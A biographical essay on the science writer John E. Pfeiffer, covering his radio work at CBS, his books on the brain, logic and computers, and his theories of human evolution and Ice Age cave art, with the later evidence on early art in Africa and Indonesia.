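# John E. Pfeiffer: science writer on brains, computers and human evolution

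## Who was John Pfeiffer, and how did he make a living from science writing?

John E. Pfeiffer (1914 or 1915 to 1999) was an American science writer who explained brain research and computers to general readers in the 1950s and early 1960s, then spent the rest of his career on human prehistory. Colleges adopted his best-known book, *The Emergence of Man* (1969), for their courses. Earlier, he had been an editor at *Newsweek* and at the radio network CBS. He freelanced for most of his life, largely from Bucks County, Pennsylvania. John R. Pfeiffer, a scholar of science fiction, is a different person.

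Most of the personal detail comes from a single memoir, *John Pfeiffer*, which the science writer Jonathan Weiner (1999) wrote for the newsletter *ScienceWriters* in the autumn of Pfeiffer's death. It is a tribute by a friend and disciple. They became friends late in Pfeiffer's life. Weiner took a course that Pfeiffer helped to run in 1986, when Pfeiffer was already past seventy. He therefore learned about the earlier career second-hand, from a man who, he wrote, "always hated questions about himself". He names Pfeiffer's jobs but dates none of them. A few documents from the time establish some of the details.

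Pfeiffer's year of birth is uncertain. The Virtual International Authority File (VIAF), which pools author records from libraries around the world, gives 1914 in some entries and 1915 in others. Weiner's memory of his age in 1986 fits either year.

### Newsweek, CBS and advertising

Pfeiffer wavered between physics and poetry at college and chose physics. Weiner does not name the college or the year Pfeiffer left it. The earliest dated record of his writing is the book *Science in Your Life*, which VIAF lists under 1939, when he was in his mid-twenties.

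He was on the staff of *Newsweek* by late 1941. The staff list in the 17 November issue (Newsweek, 1941) includes a "John Pfeiffer" among sixteen assistant editors, without giving his subject. The magazine ran a science section that week, and the listing is consistent with Weiner's statement that Pfeiffer was at one time its science editor. Weiner is the only source for that title, and the dates on which Pfeiffer joined and left are missing.

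The evidence for his work at CBS is better, because he wrote about it while he was doing it. *Science on the air* (Pfeiffer, 1948), published in the July issue of *Physics Today*, lists the Columbia Broadcasting System as his affiliation. Here too, only Weiner calls him science editor. CBS was the only major network with a science department, according to the article, so it was the only one that employed people to do his kind of work. The article also says that no other major network had given full coverage to a scientific convention, as CBS had for the December 1947 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago.

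The article is also the fullest account he left of how he thought popular science should work, at least in broadcasting. A soap opera drew millions more listeners than any science programme, and Pfeiffer blamed both broadcasters and scientists. He thought broadcasters took their science ready-made from scientists, who thought too much about what they wanted to say. He asked readers to imagine a nuclear physicist tapping someone on the shoulder at a football game, and said the physicist would need something dramatic to say.

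Pfeiffer thought radio was better at conveying attitudes and feelings than facts. He advised scientists who wanted to talk on air about the international control of atomic energy to write down the ten most important points and then strike out nine. Anyone who insisted on covering all ten would need ten programmes. He expected scientists to object that one point could not convey the logic of the argument or the size of the problem. He answered that it was better to reach a large audience with one part of the case than a small audience with all of it.

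Pfeiffer mainly criticized what he called the "platform ritual", the convention of an expert talking down to an audience too awed to ask simple questions. He thought such an expert soon mistakes rapt attention for understanding. The listeners go home impressed but without having learned anything, and some come to resent a subject they feel they cannot follow. He found the ritual even in radio drama, where a scientist would interrupt a good scene to lecture the other characters. He reported that audience surveys showed interest falling at exactly those moments.

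Pfeiffer's remedy was an "audience-first technique". He wanted writers to begin with something that already mattered to people, such as arguing, getting a job or playing games, and then look for relevant research. Writers usually did the reverse, choosing a scientific subject and then looking for human interest to add. CBS had tried Pfeiffer's approach in a series called *March of Science*. "Why We Laugh" covered attempts to study humour scientifically, with the radio comedian Robert Q. Lewis playing a radio comedian. "Playing the Game", broadcast during the basketball season with the sports announcer Red Barber, used a basketball story to present tests of athletes' reaction time and muscular coordination. For interviews, Pfeiffer wanted unscripted conversation that included a real layman, such as an airplane mechanic questioning an aeronautical researcher.

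Pfeiffer thought these programmes had gone well, but he was judging his own network's work and cited only "preliminary reports", without audience figures. Millions of Americans had first encountered science through the weapons of the war, and he wanted the programmes to teach them how science worked and how it could be used in peacetime as well.

He was soon writing for magazines on many subjects. Scientific American published his articles on enzymes, symbolic logic (a notation that handles statements by fixed rules, as algebra handles numbers), the Office of Naval Research's funding of basic science, and the summer's work at the Marine Biological Laboratory in Woods Hole, Massachusetts. The Woods Hole article dates from 1949, so his connection to the place where he later taught went back at least 37 years.

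He also spent a year on Madison Avenue, the centre of the New York advertising business, though the date is unknown. He hated it, according to Weiner, but the money helped him to leave the city and write full time. In the spring of 1952 he was described as a professional science writer of New York City, so he moved to Pennsylvania after that, probably by May 1957, when the local newspapers reported that he had got lost in a cave near Easton.

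### What paid for the work

Pfeiffer's first outside funding on record is a fellowship from the John Simon Guggenheim Memorial Foundation, which supports research and creative work. The American Institute of Physics reported the year's awards in the June 1952 issue of *Physics Today*. Nearly everyone listed was an academic or a research scientist. Chemistry and biochemistry had the most fellows, twenty, against fourteen for the mathematical sciences, seven for earth science and five for physics. Pfeiffer received the only award under "Popular Science", for studies of recent theories of the evolution of the universe. Fellowships normally ran for one year and paid about $3,000, though the notice does not give his stipend. He received a second Guggenheim in 1954.

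The 1952 project may have become *The Changing Universe* (Random House, 1956), subtitled "the story of the new astronomy". The subject fits, and four years is a plausible interval. But there is no mention of the fellowship in the book's catalogue entry, and *From Galaxies to Man*, subtitled "a story of the beginnings of things", fits the project's description at least as well. Pfeiffer could also have used the same reading for both books.

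Pfeiffer kept applying for grants, and told Weiner that grant writing had been a sort of second career. Weiner doesn't name the funders or the amounts. Pfeiffer's steadiest support seems to have come from students in college courses that assigned *The Emergence of Man*. When younger writers pressed him on how he had supported himself, he said that having the book adopted for courses had been like winning a MacArthur Fellowship, a large American award that winners can spend as they like. By 1986 the book was in its fourth edition, retitled *The Emergence of Humankind*. There are no sales figures, but a textbook that reaches a fourth edition in 17 years has found a regular market.

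Journalism brought in more money. In the 1980s he wrote often for *Smithsonian* magazine, sometimes on subjects far from prehistory, such as life aboard a battleship in the Pacific. He also reviewed books. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Reader, John 1937-* quotes his review, in the *New York Times Book Review*, of *Missing Links*, John Reader's history of the search for human ancestors. He told Weiner that anyone who disliked paying for their own health insurance should not be a freelancer.

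### The books

| Year | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | *Science in Your Life* | General science |
| 1955 | *The Human Brain* | Brain research and mental illness |
| 1956 | *The Changing Universe* | Astronomy |
| 1962 | *The Thinking Machine* | Computers |
| 1963 | *The Search for Early Man* | Prehistory |
| 1964 or earlier | *From Galaxies to Man* | Origins, from the universe to human beings |
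| 1964 | *The Cell* | Cell biology |
| 1968 | *New Look at Education* | Systems analysis in schools and colleges |
| 1969 | *The Emergence of Man* | Human evolution |
| 1977 | *The Emergence of Society* | The prehistory of complex societies |
| 1982 | *The Creative Explosion* | The origins of art and religion |

Until the late 1960s Pfeiffer changed subject with almost every book. The least typical was *New Look at Education*, about systems analysis, a planning method that treats an organisation as a set of connected parts and compares the likely costs and results of different ways of running it. From 1969 onward, his main books were all about human evolution and prehistory.

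Many of his books were translated. VIAF lists versions in German, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Swedish, Arabic, Hebrew, Persian and Japanese. The Persian *From Galaxies to Man* is dated 1964, which explains the date in the table. VIAF also lists several undated titles on genetics, DNA and sociobiology under his name. How much he earned from the translations is unknown.

### How he worked

Pfeiffer got his material from people. The acknowledgements in *The Emergence of Man* fill more than four pages of small type, by Weiner's account, and name hundreds of anthropologists, archaeologists, fossil hunters and flint-knappers (people who make stone tools by the old methods). He had built up these contacts over decades and kept them up. He spent part of every winter at the Stanford faculty club as the guest of friends in the anthropology department, and every summer at Woods Hole. After the first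 edition came out, Margaret Mead, the most famous American anthropologist of the time, invited him to dinner to argue over details.

Pfeiffer also visited archaeological sites. Weiner writes that he climbed down into "every cave and gorge", from Olduvai in Tanzania, where the Leakey family found early human fossils, to the painted cave of Altamira in Spain and the Neanderthal site of Combe Grenal in France. "Every" is a friend's exaggeration, but Pfeiffer certainly made a habit of visiting sites. He also read heavily, and the first edition of *The Emergence of Man* (1969) has 477 pages, including 14 of bibliography.

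Weiner describes an interview with Pfeiffer as one more enthusiastic conversation. Pfeiffer had asked for something close to that from radio in 1948, and it may be the clearest link between his work as a broadcaster and as an author. He drew skulls on paper napkins over lunch. When Weiner fretted about how to begin an article, Pfeiffer traced a large circle in the air and asked, "Where do you go in?" The question implies that a subject has no natural starting point and that a writer may begin wherever a reader can follow, which again puts the audience first.

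Weiner, a friend of Pfeiffer's, calls the resulting prose "plain, sane, and passionate". *Guide to the Brain*, a review of the British edition of *The Human Brain* in the *New Zealand Listener* of April 1956, praised the first ten chapters as accurate, plainly presented and accessible to most people. The reviewer liked the six chapters on mental disease less and wondered whether their emphasis on brain surgery pandered to morbid interest. Pfeiffer's drive to catch an audience, which he had firmly defended at CBS, had exposed him to this criticism.

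### Teaching and younger writers

In the summer of 1986, the Marine Biological Laboratory at Woods Hole held its first science-writing course, in which a small class of writers spent eight weeks learning biology by doing it. James Shreeve, the laboratory's public relations officer, had the idea, and Pfeiffer helped him run the course. This is the only teaching role Weiner describes. Pfeiffer spent winters at Stanford visiting friends, and Weiner mentions no university appointment there or elsewhere.

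Pfeiffer influenced other science writers mostly through friendship. Shreeve left the laboratory to tour the painted caves and meet Pfeiffer's toolmakers and fossil hunters, carrying letters of introduction from him, and dedicated the resulting book, *The Neanderthal Enigma*, to him. Weiner and his wife moved to Bucks County soon after the course. Pfeiffer introduced Weiner to his own editor at *Smithsonian* and gave a dinner for him to meet the biologist John Bonner. Bonner in turn introduced Weiner to Peter and Rosemary Grant, who were studying evolution as it happened among the finches of the Galápagos Islands. When Weiner rang Pfeiffer that evening to tell him about them, Pfeiffer said, "Start yesterday!" The resulting book, *The Beak of the Finch*, won a Pulitzer Prize. Weiner believed that dozens of other science writers had taken Pfeiffer as a model. Besides himself and Shreeve, he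 names only the journalist Boyce Rensberger, so the wider claim is an impression, though Weiner was well placed to form it.

While Weiner wrote about finches, Pfeiffer was working on a last large book. He thought Western society was moving away from competition and toward altruism and cooperation, and he was interviewing economists, labour leaders and entrepreneurs about it. Weiner places the research around the time of the student occupation of Tiananmen Square, in 1989. Weiner was not persuaded by the thesis, and remarked that it sounded less like a description of society than of Pfeiffer. His memoir includes none of the book's text, so readers can't judge the thesis from it. A series of small strokes was by then making it hard for Pfeiffer to sit and type, and he told Weiner that he was sure he was on to something but might never get it on paper. He died in September 1999 without finishing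 the book or his last article for *Smithsonian*.

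## What did Pfeiffer tell the public about brains and thinking machines?

Pfeiffer wrote about logic, brains and computers from the magazine article "Symbolic Logic" in December 1950 to the book *The Thinking Machine* in 1962. His guide to the brain, *The Human Brain* (1955), ended with two chapters on "electronic brains", as the press then called digital computers. His view of the mind is clearest in that book, because a reviewer in New Zealand disagreed with it and gave reasons.

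### Ideas handled like numbers

Pfeiffer's *Symbolic Logic* ran to three pages in Scientific American. The summary under its title describes symbolic logic as a language that "manipulates ideas as algebra manipulates numbers" and that had already worked well on practical problems requiring precise, economical reasoning. Magazine editors often write such summaries, so the wording may not be Pfeiffer's.

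An insurance company might have a rule to pay a claim if the policy is in force and the claim arrived within ninety days. If *p* stands for "the policy is in force" and *q* for "the claim arrived within ninety days", the condition for paying is *p AND q*. This formula is true when both letters are true and false in the other three cases, whatever the letters stand for.

Each of the two conditions can be represented by a switch that is closed when the condition holds and open when it does not. If the switches are wired one after the other between a battery and a lamp, current has to pass through both to reach the lamp.

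| Policy in force? | Claim on time? | First switch | Second switch | Lamp (pay?) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Closed | Closed | Lit |
| Yes | No | Closed | Open | Dark |
| No | Yes | Open | Closed | Dark |
| No | No | Open | Open | Dark |

As a student, Claude Shannon (1938) worked out an algebra for such circuits in *A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits*. He wrote 0 for a closed circuit, 1 for an open one, and a plus sign for two circuits joined end to end. The insurance circuit is *X + Y*, and the lamp lights when the sum is 0. The sums match ordinary arithmetic except that 1 + 1 = 1, because two open switches in a row block the current just as one does.

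The algebra becomes useful when there are several rules to combine. Suppose the company adds a second clause: pay if the policy is in force and a manager has excused the delay. If *r* stands for the excuse, the two clauses together are *(p AND q) OR (p AND r)*, which takes four switches, in two pairs wired side by side. Because *p* appears in both pairs, it factors out, just as *a* does when *ab + ac* becomes *a(b + c)*. The shorter rule, *p AND (q OR r)*, always gives the same answer, but it needs only three switches and would be easier for a clerk to follow.

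The algebra can't settle whether a claim "arrived" if the postman left it at a locked office on the ninetieth day. Somebody has to decide what "arrived" means before a symbol can represent it. The algebra works on the truth or falsehood of whole statements, so "manipulates ideas" overstates what it does.

Edmund Berkeley, one of the keenest American promoters of symbolic logic, worked at the Prudential insurance company and by 1937 was using the method to sort out the conditions in insurance contracts. Sugimoto (2010), in *Making Computers Logical*, recounts that Berkeley thought the subject was "waiting for a popularizer" and decided to be that person. In 1947 two Harvard students, Theodore Kalin and William Burkhart, built a small machine that tested every combination of a set of conditions. It could test all 128 combinations of seven conditions in a minute and a quarter. Prudential rented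 it for more than a year. The magazine's talk of practical success therefore had some basis, though Sugimoto gives no figure for what the company gained.

In October 1950, Berkeley was still complaining in the journal *Science* that only a few scientists understood symbolic logic. Pfeiffer's article came out two months later. No record shows whether the two men had been in touch. In *Algebra in Electronic Design* (1952), Berkeley went on to teach radio hobbyists how to represent switches and relays as formulas.

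Sugimoto thinks engineers did not build the first computers out of symbolic logic, although readers of such articles could easily conclude that they had. Shannon's paper dealt with telephone and control circuits, and few computer builders outside Bell Telephone Laboratories referred to it at the time. ENIAC and the Harvard Mark I, two of the best-known early machines, worked in ordinary decimal numbers. In Sugimoto's account, the link between Shannon's algebra and computers came to seem obvious largely because of Berkeley's popular writing. It is unclear whether Pfeiffer helped, since the summary of his article mentions practical problems but not computers.

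In February 1951 *Scientific American* printed letters about the article from seven correspondents, along with one from Pfeiffer, presumably a reply. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, which specialists read, then covered the article and the letters together in a notice headed *John E. Pfeiffer. Symbolic logic* (1951). The journal tried to cover everything published on the subject, so being noticed there was not in itself a sign of approval. The citation does not show whether the correspondents objected to the article or, if they did, on what grounds.

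### A guide to the brain

*The Human Brain* had ten chapters on the brain, six on mental disease and two on electronic brains, by the count in *Guide to the Brain*, a *New Zealand Listener* review. According to the Kirkus Reviews notice, also titled *The Human Brain*, Pfeiffer covered how the brain evolved, how it changes with age, brain waves, memory, sleep, dreaming and pain. He also described the shock, drug and surgical treatments then used for mental illness at a state hospital.

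The *Listener*'s reviewer complained that the book leaned heavily towards brain surgery. In the early 1950s surgeons were still treating some psychiatric patients by cutting connections in the frontal lobes, and Egas Moniz, who invented the operation, had shared a Nobel Prize in 1949. Chlorpromazine, the first widely used antipsychotic drug, reached American hospitals only in 1954, and drugs largely displaced the operation over the following years. If the reviewer was right about Pfeiffer's emphasis, his account of treatment was about to go out of date, though he could hardly have known that in 1955.

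The reviewer, who signed as J.D.McD., called the chapters on memory "masterly" but also saw a philosophical commitment in the book. According to the review, readers who believed that "mind is merely the brain in action" would learn from it, while those who thought the mind was something more would have difficulty with it, because Pfeiffer found the experimental data sufficient to account for the phenomena he described.

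That last remark is a polite but serious objection. Experimenters in the 1950s could show that damage to one part of the brain impairs speech, or that brain waves change in sleep. They had no comparable findings on why pain feels like anything at all. A writer who picks phenomena that experiments explain well has not shown that experiments can explain the others.

In Pfeiffer's defence, he was writing a guide to a science, and the researchers he wrote about had worked productively on the assumption that they could explain behaviour by studying the brain. A popular book could reasonably adopt that assumption without first refuting everyone who believed in a mind separate from the brain. The reviewer is also the only source for the claim that Pfeiffer held the view so firmly.

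If the mind is the brain in action, then at least one physical object thinks, and it is hard to see why no other kind could, including the computers that Pfeiffer covers in two chapters. He went on to speculate about whether a machine could have original thoughts, but the reviewer, who was impatient with the question, does not record which answer Pfeiffer favored. Kirkus does not mention the computer chapters, which an American reviewer may have thought peripheral to the book.

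### Can a machine do more than its designer put in?

The *Listener*'s reviewer thought the question of whether machines could be original was easy. The reviewer called computers "simple things" and said that anyone who writes a machine's instructions "practically designs the machine". On this view, any cleverness in the result is that person's. Ada Lovelace had made much the same point in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never built.

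The argument fits many machines of the 1950s. Berkeley's firm built Relay Moe to play tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses) using several strategies. People could beat it only because its designers had included a strategy that gave the human opponent a chance to win.

A checkers (draughts) program by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, is much harder to fit. By 1955, the year Pfeiffer's book came out, Samuel had a version that could learn, and in 1959 he explained his methods in IBM's research journal. The program looked several moves ahead and scored each position with a weighted sum of features such as the balance of pieces and the freedom to move. It then compared its first estimate of a position with the value it got by looking ahead, and adjusted the weights to bring the two closer together. One copy learned this way while playing a second copy whose weights stayed fixed. When the learner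 won, the second copy took over its weights and they played again. Samuel reported that a computer could learn within eight or ten hours of play to beat the person who had programmed it.

The reviewer was right that somebody had framed the instructions, but wrong to think this settled the matter, because designing how a machine learns leaves open much of what it will end up doing. Samuel chose the list of features and the procedure for adjusting the weights, but he did not know what the weights should be and could not have supplied better play than his own.

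People who knew the program disagreed about whether that amounts to original thought. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, writing in *Science* in 1960, used the program to argue that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations. Samuel, whose program was the best counterexample to the *Listener*'s argument, nevertheless agreed with the *Listener*. He replied to Wiener in the same journal that, malfunctions aside, a machine puts out only what people have put into it.

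### The machine with its own power supply

The reviewer also complained that Pfeiffer had not thought of a machine with "control of its own power source", though comic strips and physicists had. The review calls such a machine "dangerous" without explaining why. Presumably the danger is that people could not stop it by unplugging it. That concern is compatible with the reviewer's low opinion of machine originality, because a machine that follows its instructions exactly can still do harm if the instructions are bad and nobody can turn it off.

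Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, had already built a harmless version in the late 1940s, a set of small wheeled robots that he called tortoises. They steered by light, and when their batteries ran low they went to a lighted hutch to recharge. Walter described them in *Scientific American* in May 1950, seven months before Pfeiffer's article on logic appeared there. The reviewer's statement was too hasty, because anyone could pick up a tortoise and switch it off. The danger depends on what a machine can do before somebody stops it, and that depends only partly on its power supply.

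Pfeiffer had a precedent in Berkeley's *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think* (1949). Berkeley began with the question of whether machines can think and ended with a chapter, "Social Control", on how society might control them. He answered yes to the first question, because he counted calculating, drawing conclusions and choosing as thinking. Much of his concern about control was with work. He asked what employees should do when a machine makes their years of training worthless, and how a business would sell its goods once machines had taken its customers' jobs. These are political questions, which being able to switch a machine off would not resolve.

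The omission in *The Human Brain* looks like a missed opportunity compared with Berkeley's chapter, though the reviewer names only that one, and Pfeiffer may well have discussed other dangers, or unemployment, in those two chapters.

The two men also wrote for different readers. Kirkus Reviews' *Giant Brains or Machines That Think* (1949) called Berkeley's book too technical to assess and directed it to "the scientifically initiated reader". Kirkus thought *The Human Brain* suitable for a general audience. Berkeley's book had nevertheless sold more than 15,000 copies by 1958, according to Sugimoto, while no sales figures for Pfeiffer's are on record. Berkeley also sold electrical kits to teenagers, because he wanted people to understand computers by wiring up circuits themselves. His 1955 Geniac kit offered 33 experiments and included a reprint of Shannon's 1938 paper. Pfeiffer approached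 computers through the brain and gave them two of his eighteen chapters.

### The Thinking Machine

In 1962 J. B. Lippincott of Philadelphia published Pfeiffer's *The Thinking Machine*, a 242-page book about computers. The Computer History Museum's catalogue lists him as the author. A Dutch bookseller gives the subtitle as "Everyman's introduction to the world of electronic devices" and lists communicating with computers, artificial intelligence, Shannon and ENIAC among its subjects. An American bookseller lists the first edition as part of the "Popular Science Living Library Program", which sounds like a series for general readers.

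Artificial intelligence was the newest of the listed subjects. The field took its name from a 1956 summer conference at Dartmouth College, so few of the people the subtitle addresses would have known the term in 1962. Shannon's inclusion suggests some continuity with the 1950 article, since his algebra of switches applied symbolic logic to electrical circuits. But Shannon also built machines that played games and solved mazes, and Pfeiffer may have been more interested in those.

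These catalogue records and booksellers' notes list only subjects, so they do not show what Pfeiffer argued or whether he believed that machines think. The title does not show this either, since an author can use such a phrase to make a claim, ask a question or simply sell a book. The records and notes contain nothing about work, control or danger, and no review from 1962 or 1963 has been found.

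On 26 October 1960, CBS, where Pfeiffer had once worked, broadcast *The Thinking Machine*, a programme it made with MIT. In it, a computer wrote a Western, and one scientist would not accept that machines think until they produced "genuinely new things". According to MIT, Samuel and Shannon both took part. No known document connects the programme with Pfeiffer or his book.

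## Why did he turn to human evolution, and what did he argue?

Pfeiffer left no known explanation of why he turned to human evolution. The closest is a friend's half-joking guess about a night in a cave. His arguments are better documented, especially in *The Creative Explosion* (1982), where he proposed that Ice Age people painted hidden caves to help the young remember what they had to know.

### The cave near Easton

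In late May 1957 Pfeiffer took three boys into Carpenter's Cave, near Easton, Pennsylvania, and they were lost for almost 24 hours. They spent the night standing in two inches of water while the flashlight batteries died. Both local and New York papers covered the rescue and quoted him calling the trip a "darn fool thing to do". He answered "That's putting it mildly" when a reporter from the *Easton Express* asked if he would find another hobby.

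After Pfeiffer's death, Weiner and James Shreeve read the clippings and noticed that in 1957 he was still known for *The Human Brain* and had not begun to write about human evolution. Weiner joked that Pfeiffer had been thoroughly embarrassed in one cave and had then spent his career climbing into all the others, but neither man offered this as a serious theory. Weiner had tried to find out from Pfeiffer how he became an expert on caves, and never got an answer.

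The dates give the guess little support. Pfeiffer's first book on prehistory, *The Search for Early Man*, written with the editors of *Horizon* magazine, came out six years after the accident and a year after his book on computers. He then wrote about cells and school planning before returning to prehistory in 1969. That night underground might explain an interest in caves, but not in fossils or apes.

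His earlier work suggests a more ordinary explanation. He had described the evolution of the brain in 1955, and he had won a fellowship to study theories of how the universe evolved, so human origins were a natural next subject. This is also a guess, but it doesn't depend on a single night. It is easier to see why he stayed with the subject, since *The Emergence of Man* brought him a steady income from college courses.

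### *The Emergence of Man*

Pfeiffer's 1969 book, according to its jacket, takes readers "from wilderness to metropolis in 25,000,000 years". Kirkus Reviews called it "several books in one". Pfeiffer summarized the fossil evidence from early primates to modern humans, along with newer theories about how human ancestors moved from forest to savannah and from hunting small animals to large ones.

Bones and stone tools reveal little about how their owners behaved, so Pfeiffer also drew on studies of living primates and people. He described field studies of apes and monkeys, whose behaviour may give clues to that of the ancestors they share with humans. He wrote about Aboriginal Australians and the Bushmen of southern Africa, some of whom still lived by hunting and gathering. He also reported on archaeologists who made and tested stone tools. In his best-remembered example, an Arizona rancher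 used a knife of obsidian, a volcanic glass, to skin a bear in two hours instead of the usual three and a half. This was a single uncontrolled trial, but it shows that a stone blade could be a very good tool.

The evidence from living hunters is harder to use. If farmers had recently driven these people into deserts, their way of life would be a poor guide to how everyone lived before farming. Pfeiffer answered that campsites in the Kalahari go back at least 20,000 years, according to Walford's *Looking Back* (1991), which draws on the 1978 edition. The campsites show that people had long lived there, but not that they had always lived in the same way. In *Land Filled with Flies* (1989), the anthropologist Edwin Wilmsen argued that Kalahari foragers had traded with herders and worked for them for centuries.

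Pfeiffer's most general claim was that behaviour patterns formed in prehistory, under conditions that have since vanished, "continue to influence current behaviour". Walford, writing in a small political journal, used the book against greens and socialists who idealized the first human communities. He noted Pfeiffer's view that prehistoric hunters had probably helped to wipe out several species. He also cited a rough estimate by the anthropologist Joseph Birdsell that Aboriginal Australians had once killed between 15 and 50 per cent of their children, because a hunting life required it.

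Almost everyone would accept that some old tendencies survive, but people disagree about which ones, how strong they are, and whether they are inherited or learned in childhood. In one of Walford's examples, children in many countries were reaching puberty three to five years earlier than a century before because they ate better. He thought this explained much of the unrest among the young. If so, a recent change in diet, rather than an old tendency, had altered behaviour within a few generations.

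Kirkus praised Pfeiffer as a careful researcher but was warier of his last chapters, where he compared human history with the development of infants and wrote about language, play and art. The reviewer found them "thick with theory, highly debatable, but fun". In an epilogue Pfeiffer returned to his earlier subject, looking ahead to a "computer phase of culture". His later work on art also had its beginnings in this book, where he described crawling through spaces like torpedo tubes to reach cave drawings. His description led the reviewer to wonder what ritual purpose such inaccessible pictures could have had.

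The archaeology journal *Antiquity* reviewed the book under the heading *John E. Pfeiffer* (1970), and a member of CARTA, a research centre on human origins in San Diego, later suggested the first edition for the centre's reading list. New editions followed in 1972 and 1978, and the fourth was retitled *The Emergence of Humankind* (1985). A course book on this subject went out of date quickly. The skeleton known as Lucy, for example, was found in Ethiopia in 1974, two years after the second edition.

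### *The Emergence of Society*

Pfeiffer's *The Emergence of Society* (1977) was a 512-page sequel with 21 pages of bibliography. He subtitled it "a prehistory of the establishment". "The establishment" was then the usual term for the people who run things, so he evidently meant to explain how some people came to rank above others.

His explanation is known only indirectly. In 1982 Kirkus Reviews noted that *The Creative Explosion* repeated themes from his earlier books on prehistory: population pressure, a more settled life, changes in climate and food, and a division of society into "knowers and doers". The reviewer did not say which theme came from which book, but all would suit a prehistory of the establishment.

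They would also fit the research of the time. In the 1970s, archaeologists were giving up the search for a single cause of the first states, such as irrigation or conquest, and looking at how several causes worked together. A typical account began with population growth, which left people less room to move away from a shortage or a quarrel. They settled and stored food, and somebody had to guard the stores and share them out. Whoever did that gained power and could pass it to their children. Pfeiffer's list of causes resembles this account, though he may have combined them differently.

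### *The Creative Explosion*

In *The Creative Explosion*, Pfeiffer (1982) set out to explain the cave pictures of France and Spain. As he understood the evidence, cave art appeared suddenly about 30,000 years ago, in the Upper Paleolithic (the last part of the Old Stone Age), and flourished until about 10,000 years ago. He wanted to know why it began then and there.

Kirkus named the causes Pfeiffer proposed without explaining every link between them, so this account infers some of the links. As the climate and food supply changed, populations grew and people stayed longer in one place. Larger, more settled groups had more to keep track of, and Pfeiffer called the result an information explosion. Some people became specialists in this knowledge, the "knowers" of his two-level society. They had no writing, so they had to fix what they knew in the next generation's memory.

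Pfeiffer thought the caves had served this purpose. He distinguished pictures that anyone could walk up to, such as the broad scenes of horses, bison and oxen in central chambers, from secret ones at the end of twisting passages and steep descents. He suggested that adults took children to the secret pictures for rites of passage and taught them important lore there. The darkness and the difficult journey would have put the children into what he called a "twilight" state of mind, and the pictures would have served as memory aids.

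The idea resembles a much later technique that Yates (1966), in *The Art of Memory*, traced through European history. People who wanted to remember a long list imagined a building or landscape, put each item in a particular place, and then mentally walked through it to recall them. Weiner found a copy of Yates's book among the books from Pfeiffer's study, many of which had his pencilled notes in them. Pfeiffer may have got the idea there, though owning the book does not prove it. A painted cave would have worked somewhat differently, because the children went to a real place, and perhaps only once.

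His best evidence was children's footprints near some of the hidden art. The footprints show that children went into the caves, but not that anyone was teaching them. Dale Guthrie, a zoologist, argued in *The Nature of Paleolithic Art* (2005) that adolescents made much of the art themselves, for fun. Pfeiffer's idea also explains only the hidden art, so the great scenes in the open chambers would need another explanation.

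The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey went further in *Cave art, autism, and the evolution of the human mind*. He compared the cave paintings with the drawings of Nadia, an autistic girl born in Nottingham in 1967, who had hardly any spoken language at six but drew with remarkable skill. He concluded that the cave painters might have been largely self-taught and had "no great interest in communication". If he was right, they did not make the pictures to teach, though other people could still have used them for teaching. But one gifted child shows only that a person can draw well without much language, not that the cave painters did.

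Reviewers liked the book but were less convinced by its theory. John Updike raved about it in the *New Yorker*, according to Weiner. Kirkus admired Pfeiffer's eye for detail when crawling through caves and his skill in surveying other people's research. Its reviewer was less enthusiastic about the causes, introducing them with a row of question marks, and found little new in his account of earlier human ancestors. *Antiquity* also reviewed this book in 1984, under the title *John E. Pfeiffer*, and Cornell University Press reissued it in 1985.

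Pfeiffer discussed rival theories, including hunting magic and fertility symbols, and concluded that every theory needed much more work. On National Public Radio he said, "We'll never know what those paintings meant to the people who painted them," but added that they had clearly meant a lot. This is consistent with his theory, because one can argue that pictures aided memory without knowing what they helped people remember.

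### Earlier art in Africa and Indonesia

The title of Pfeiffer's book became one of the usual names for the view that modern behaviour arrived suddenly in Europe. Dissanayake (2018), in *Ancestral Minds and The Spectrum of Symbol*, says this view was mainstream until recently and that its supporters usually attribute the change to a mutation in the brain. Pfeiffer seems to have explained it differently, since the causes Kirkus reported were population, climate and social life, not a mutation.

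The main challenge came in 2000, when the archaeologists Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued that modern behaviour built up piece by piece, much of it earlier and in Africa. This is now called the gradualist view. By Dissanayake's account, they pointed to advanced tools, long-distance trade, burials, planning and distinct local styles, which archaeologists had treated as signs of the European revolution. They found that these traits appeared in Africa at separate times and places. Later discoveries strengthened their case, and Dissanayake reports that most researchers now accept it.

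Pictures since found in Indonesia are older than any that modern humans are known to have made in Europe. Dissanayake mistakenly gives 2000 as the year when dated paintings were first reported on the island of Sulawesi. *The Dawn of Prehistoric Rock Art* reproduces *Nature*'s October 2014 announcement of the dates, and in *Into the Past*, Ross, Westaway and colleagues (2016) still described the dating, which gave a minimum age of 39,900 years, as "recent".

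Researchers date a painting from the mineral crust on top of it. Water running down a cave wall leaves a thin layer of calcite containing a little uranium, which decays into thorium at a known rate. The more thorium relative to uranium, the older the crust. The paint was there first, so it must be at least as old as the crust and may be much older.

In *Narrative cave art in Indonesia by 51,200 years ago* (2024), a team working on Sulawesi described using a laser to analyse much smaller spots of crust. The crust over a scene of human-like figures with a pig was 53,500 years old, give or take 2,300, so the team gave the scene a minimum age of 51,200 years. In January 2026 the same researchers reported a hand stencil at least 67,800 years old in Liang Metanduno, a cave on Muna, an island off Sulawesi. According to Nature Asia's *Archaeology* (2026), the stencil is about 1,100 years older than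 the previous record. AsiaOne's *The world's oldest cave paintings in Indonesia under threat of wildfires* (October 2026) still described the art of Sulawesi as the oldest known.

| Place | Age in years | Find |
|---|---|---|
| Kapthurin, Kenya, and Twin Rivers, Zambia | About 270,000 | Pigment |
| Pinnacle Point, South Africa | 164,000 | More than fifty pieces of red ochre, some ground or scraped |
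| Blombos Cave, South Africa | 100,000 | Tools and shells for mixing paint |
| Blombos Cave, South Africa | 77,000 | Ochre engraved with a zigzag pattern |
| Liang Metanduno, Indonesia | At least 67,800 | Hand stencil |
| Leang Karampuang, Indonesia | At least 51,200 | Human-like figures with a pig |
| Swabian Jura, Germany | About 40,000 | Figurines |
| Chauvet, France | About 36,000 | Paintings and engravings |

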